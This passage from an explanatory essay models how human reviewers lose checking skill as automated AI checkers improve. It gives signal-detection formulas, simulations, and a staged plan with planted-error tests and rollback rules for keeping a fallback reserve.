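d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

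Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 95 percent becomes 1.645 and 5 percent becomes −1.645. A reviewer who flags 50 percent of the bad changes and 5 percent of the good ones has a d′ of 1.645, as does one who flags 79 percent of the bad and 20 percent of the good. The second reviewer flags changes more readily but is no better at telling good from bad.

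Independent sources of evidence add up when d′ is squared:

d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + automated checker

Baseline evidence is what people without special training for the task would notice. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, the baseline contributes 0.25, skill 2.46 and the checker 6.25, for a total of 8.96. The square root of that total, d′, is about 2.99, and the team catches 91 percent of errors with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If the checker fails, the total drops to 2.71 and the team catches 50 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

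The reviewers' score and the checker's score can be added together only if the two make unrelated mistakes. An organization can test this by scoring the reviewers alone, the checker alone, and both together. If the combined score is lower than the sum, the reviewers and the checker may be catching some of the same errors, or the reviewers may be deferring to the checker.

### Why a better checker weakens the reserve

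The table shows how much one extra unit of skill improves detection for the same team. The calculations use Gan and Gan's formula and their three checkers.

| Checker's d′² | Errors caught now | With one more unit of skill | Gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (not working) | 50% | 61% | 11.0 |
| 2.25 | 72% | 79% | 6.7 |
| 6.25 | 91% | 93% | 2.3 |
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 |

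Training costs the same in every row, but with the best checker it helps only during an outage. So even an organization that foresees the loss of skill trains less as its checker improves.

Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differ only in their checkers. All three bear the full cost of the errors they miss and have gone a long time without an outage.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
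| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with invented parameters, and a "period" could be a month or a year. People with no special training would catch about 13 percent, so the reviewers with the strongest checker have lost most of their expertise.

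The recovery looks quick because new training takes effect after one period in the simulation. Detection would stay low for much longer in a job that takes years to learn.

A better checker can sometimes make human skill more valuable. Some tools produce results that only an expert can interpret. Skill can also gain value when evidence is weak and the organization tolerates a false alarm rate below about 2.3 percent. Reviewers are then rarely sure enough to flag anything, and a somewhat better checker can bring more cases close to the point where a skilled person's extra evidence determines whether they are flagged. This second effect occurs only while the team catches fewer than half of the errors, so it is unlikely to keep skill valuable once the checker is good.

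How much reason an organization has to train depends on the pattern of outages as well as average uptime. Two checkers can each be down 20 percent of the time, one in short random gaps and the other in long stretches. With long stretches, the organization has less reason to train while the checker works and much more reason once it has failed.

### Holding enough skill until help arrives

An organization can instead set a floor, a minimum share of errors that its people must be able to catch whenever the checker fails. Training that starts after the failure comes too late for the first decisions, so the organization needs more skill than the floor at the outset. If no trainees are already on the way, the rule is:

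K ≥ K* / q^(L−1)

K is the skill held when the outage starts, K* is the skill the floor requires, q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the training lag in periods.

If 90 percent of a team's skill survives each period and the lag is four periods, a team that starts with exactly the required skill has 0.90 of it after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.73 after three. To still have enough in the fourth and last period, it must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372 times the requirement. With a lag of 12 periods, it would need to start with 3.2 times the requirement.

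The rule's requirement is probably too high for many jobs, because people get practice when they check by hand during an outage. Trainees who will finish their training in time also reduce the requirement.

Suppose a team must catch 90 percent of errors without the checker, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. It needs a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. The required skill is the square of that minus the baseline of 0.25, or 8.31, which is more than three times what the team in the example has. To still catch 90 percent in the fourth period, the team would have to catch about 96 percent at the start.

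If the team accepts false alarms on 20 percent of good changes, the required skill falls by about half, to 4.26. An organization can make this adjustment on the day of the outage, without training anyone. But the extra false alarms take time to sort out when the team is already without its checker.

Skill in this formula measures accuracy, so 1.372 times the skill does not mean 1.372 times as many people. One very accurate reviewer could meet the accuracy target and still not have time to check all the work, so an organization also needs to set a separate minimum number of reviewers.

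### Other models of fallback skill

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) assumes that a firm needs human skill only when its AI stops working. In its model, a firm whose workers cannot leave invests less in skill if the AI will stop working less often, but doesn't change its investment if the AI will only do better work while running. In Gan and Gan's model, better work alone reduces the investment, because people also help catch errors while the AI is running. Gan and Gan's assumption fits review teams better, since reviewers and AI usually look at the same cases.

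Singh and colleagues also calculate how much of the work a person must stay involved in to keep their skill from declining:

share of work = forgetting rate ÷ (forgetting rate + learning rate × AI failure rate)

As AI failures become rarer, people need to be involved in more of the work, because they get less practice at coping without the AI. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, put illustrative numbers into this formula in *The Institutional Window* (2026). He calculated that people need to be involved in 75 percent of the work in software development, assuming that AI fails 30 percent of the time, and 92 percent in radiology, assuming that it fails 10 percent of the time.

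Bauer's percentages are a poor guide to how much practice a team needs. Following them would let hospitals save very little of their radiologists' time. The formula assumes that people learn only when real failures occur, but a simulator or a planted error can supply failures on demand. Nuclear operators can keep their licenses with about 11 percent of a full-time job in the control room, plus tests and simulator practice. Singh and colleagues also consider a rule in which people learn from working alongside a functioning AI, and under that rule the required share doesn't rise with reliability.

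Deciding how much checking ability to keep is harder when workers can change jobs. A firm that can't compete on pay may offer more practice to attract people who want to build their skills, but its competitors can then hire the people it trained. In one numerical example from Singh and colleagues, only one of two identical firms ends up training workers, and the other earns about 4 percent more per worker.

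Managers' incentives can make the loss worse. In the model in *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), someone who uses AI for half of their work eventually falls to half of their potential skill. A manager who foresees this may still choose that level of AI use, because output rises before skill declines. Managers who care mostly about the next few quarters choose more AI and end up with workers who are less skilled.

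*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends that model to a firm with junior and senior staff. The firm saves money immediately. In the main scenario, it loses no output until 2032, when it begins to run short of senior staff. The loss reaches 1.5 percent by 2035 and 9 percent by 2050. These dates depend on assumptions about how fast AI spreads and improves, so they are too uncertain to plan around. The delay is more plausible, since the effects of the Navy's training cuts also took years to reach its senior ranks.

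Skill loss may also be hard to reverse. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who delegate more whenever AI seems to outperform them. In this model, small differences in starting skill can lead to very different results, and more capable AI can widen the range of starting points that end in low skill. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds that this low-skill trap disappears in its model when AI-assisted work includes enough practice. Both results favor starting practice before skills visibly decline.

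### A worked example of phased replacement

Phased replacement means handing expert work to AI in steps, with fewer people kept at each step. The plan below combines Gan and Gan's measurements with lessons from the staff cuts described earlier. Nobody has tested the plan, and its numbers are invented.

A team of 20 reviews 1,000 software changes a week. Its managers want AI to do most of this. They begin with what the team would have to do if the AI failed:

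- It would postpone all but 250 urgent changes a week.
- It would have to catch 90 percent of a named type of error, such as changes that expose customer data, and could raise false alarms on up to 20 percent of good changes.
- Each reviewer can check 30 changes a week without AI.

The 250 changes would produce about 50 false alarms, each of which needs a second review. That makes 300 reviews a week, which takes 10 people. New reviewers take a year to train, and about two leave each year, so the team needs 12 when an outage starts. It also needs about two trainees at any time to replace the people who leave.

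Accuracy requires a skill level of 4.26. Suppose earlier tests showed that checkers keep 90 percent of their skill each quarter without practice. With a lag of four quarters, the reserve is 1.372 × 4.26, or 5.84, so checkers must catch about 95 percent of errors at the start.

| Stage | Reviewers | How the work is done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | People decide on every change, then see the AI's result |
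| 2 | 20 | The AI goes first on most changes; people review a fifth of them without it |
| 3 | 16 | The AI approves low-risk changes alone; people still review a fixed share without it |
| 4 | 12 | The AI approves most changes alone; people handle the rest and continue unaided practice |

Stage 1 provides a baseline, which the colonoscopy and airline studies showed to be important. In Stage 2 nobody has left yet, so if skill falls, managers can find out before they lose the people who could restore it. The one-fifth share is a guess that managers should adjust based on the test results. Cutting further than Stage 4 would need a new plan for outages, such as a second checker or postponing more changes.

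Before each staff cut, managers plant known errors in work that has already been verified and test how well staff catch them without automated help. They mix the test cases into ordinary work where possible, since people who know they are being tested may take more care, and they remove every planted error before release. Some cases should be unfamiliar, because a checker may fail when the work has changed. Human review is one more stage of verification, and its reliability also has to be established, as the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues.

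They also measure how long recent trainees took to pass the same test, instead of relying on the length of the course.

### How large the tests have to be

Small tests can detect only large differences in checking skill. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 error cases and 100 clean ones measures their example team's d′ (how well it distinguishes errors from clean cases) with a standard error of about 0.25. A test of that size can distinguish a team that catches 50 percent of errors from one that catches 90 percent, but it can't detect the skill lost in one period.

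So before a manager cuts staff, the team should have to show that it is above the reserve. A test that "found no significant decline" is not enough, because a small test would rarely find one. In the worked example, for managers to be 95 percent confident that the team is above the reserve, it would have to catch about 97 percent of the planted errors in a test with 400 error cases and 400 clean ones, or about 99 percent in a test with 100 of each.

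In the larger test, each of 20 reviewers checks 40 cases, which takes 27 weeks of one person's work in total. That is a lot of staff time, though the reviewers also get practice from it. The test measures the team's average and would not reliably identify a weak reviewer.

The managers also have to wait between cuts. If practice stopped completely, even the larger test would usually miss the loss of skill after three months, but it would usually detect the loss after a year. A year between cuts is therefore a reasonable minimum in this example, and four months of success with a smaller team would show very little.

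### When to go back a stage

The managers agree on what would make them reverse a cut before they make it, while nobody yet has a saving to defend.

| What happens | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The team misses the pass mark but still seems to catch at least 90% unaided | Stop cutting, add practice and test again |
| Estimated unaided detection falls below 90% | Return to the previous stage |
| The AI's own score on fresh cases clearly falls | Stop its solo approvals and treat it as an outage |
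| Fewer than 12 qualified reviewers remain, or training takes longer than a year | Bring reviewers back and recalculate both floors |
| A serious error of the named type gets through | Suspend solo approvals until the team knows why |

Returning to a previous stage requires qualified people, whom Michigan's agency still had and the Navy often lacked. At each cut, the managers could move the four outgoing reviewers to nearby jobs and keep them in practice for at least a year. If those reviewers leave the company, the managers will have to recruit new ones before they can return to the earlier stage.

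Mitchell and colleagues also recommend measures that the test scores do not cover, including rotating people out of oversight work and training them to recognize their own fatigue.

*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from a bank's research group, proposes a different procedure. Each job goes through five checks, covering financial benefit, loss of unwritten knowledge, resilience, regulation and public trust. A job that fails may stay human or be shared with AI, and the organization reviews each automated job every quarter. This costs less than testing reviewers and covers concerns that a detection score leaves out. But the scores come from ratings and facts about the job, with weights chosen by the group's own experts, so a manager could record that a manual fallback exists without learning whether anyone can still perform it. The researchers also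 assume that the risk to resilience falls each year as AI becomes more reliable, whereas Gan and Gan's model gives a reason to expect the risk to the human fallback to rise.

Gan and Gan propose a study that would test the main assumption behind phased replacement. Teams would receive an automated checker in random order, and researchers would measure their unaided detection before and after. Some teams, chosen at random, would get extra training. If unaided detection stayed steady without the extra training, most of the reserve would be unnecessary.

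### Whether the reserve is worth its cost

In Gan and Gan's simulation, requiring at least 50 percent detection adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because organizations using them already keep enough skill to meet that floor. With the strongest checker, the floor raises total costs by about 15 percent, but the organization still spends about a third less than it would with the middle checker. With these invented numbers, a modest reserve of human checking ability need not cancel the savings from automation, though a stricter floor would cost more.

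An organization has less reason to pay for human checking when others bear the harm from its mistakes. In the simulation, an organization that bears only 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when the middle checker fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all of it. Michigan's agency was an extreme case because its wrongful findings brought in penalty money. Where outsiders bear the harm, a regulator may have to set a minimum level of human checking.

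### A second checker or a pause

A second automated checker can also serve as backup. In the worked example, the required d′² is 4.51. A second checker contributing 4 to that total would cut the human skill needed from 4.26 to 0.26, and a slightly better one would remove the need for human skill. For many organizations, this would be cheaper than keeping a dozen people in practice.

The calculation works only if the second checker is independent of whatever disabled the first. Two AI models can make the same mistakes, and two products can depend on the same cloud service. An organization can test for shared mistakes by running the backup on errors it planted that the main checker missed. It also has to switch off the main system temporarily to learn whether the backup keeps working.

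Pausing is better still where it is safe, because it needs no skill. The team in the example already postpones three-quarters of its changes. But a security repair may be urgent, and unemployed people can't wait months for benefits. A company that says it would pause should state who can order a pause and how long customers could manage without the service.

### Errors that no human can detect

Keeping reviewers is pointless if they couldn't catch the error even with full training. Suppose the best available experts, given plenty of time, flag 20 percent of bad changes and 20 percent of good ones. Their d′, which measures how well they distinguish bad changes from good ones, is zero. They are guessing, and hiring more of them would not help. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight may sometimes be impossible. Such cases will probably become more common as AI does work that experts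 struggle to follow.

A test can at least show whether reviewers can catch the AI's errors before an organization spends money on keeping them in reserve. If they fail, the organization should test experts with more time and better tools, because tired reviewers with ten minutes per case may miss errors that people could catch under better conditions. If the experts also fail, the organization needs another safeguard, such as a formal proof that the code meets its specification or limits on what the AI can change.

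Seeded errors are less useful for testing whether a team can catch mistakes that nobody has thought of. A team that catches 97 percent of seeded errors can still miss every error of a new kind. The organization can add real errors to the test as they are discovered. It can also follow up a sample of approved work for later harm, as the breast-screening trial did by counting cancers found between screenings. Both methods find errors only after checkers have missed them, so they suit work where a single miss would not be catastrophic.
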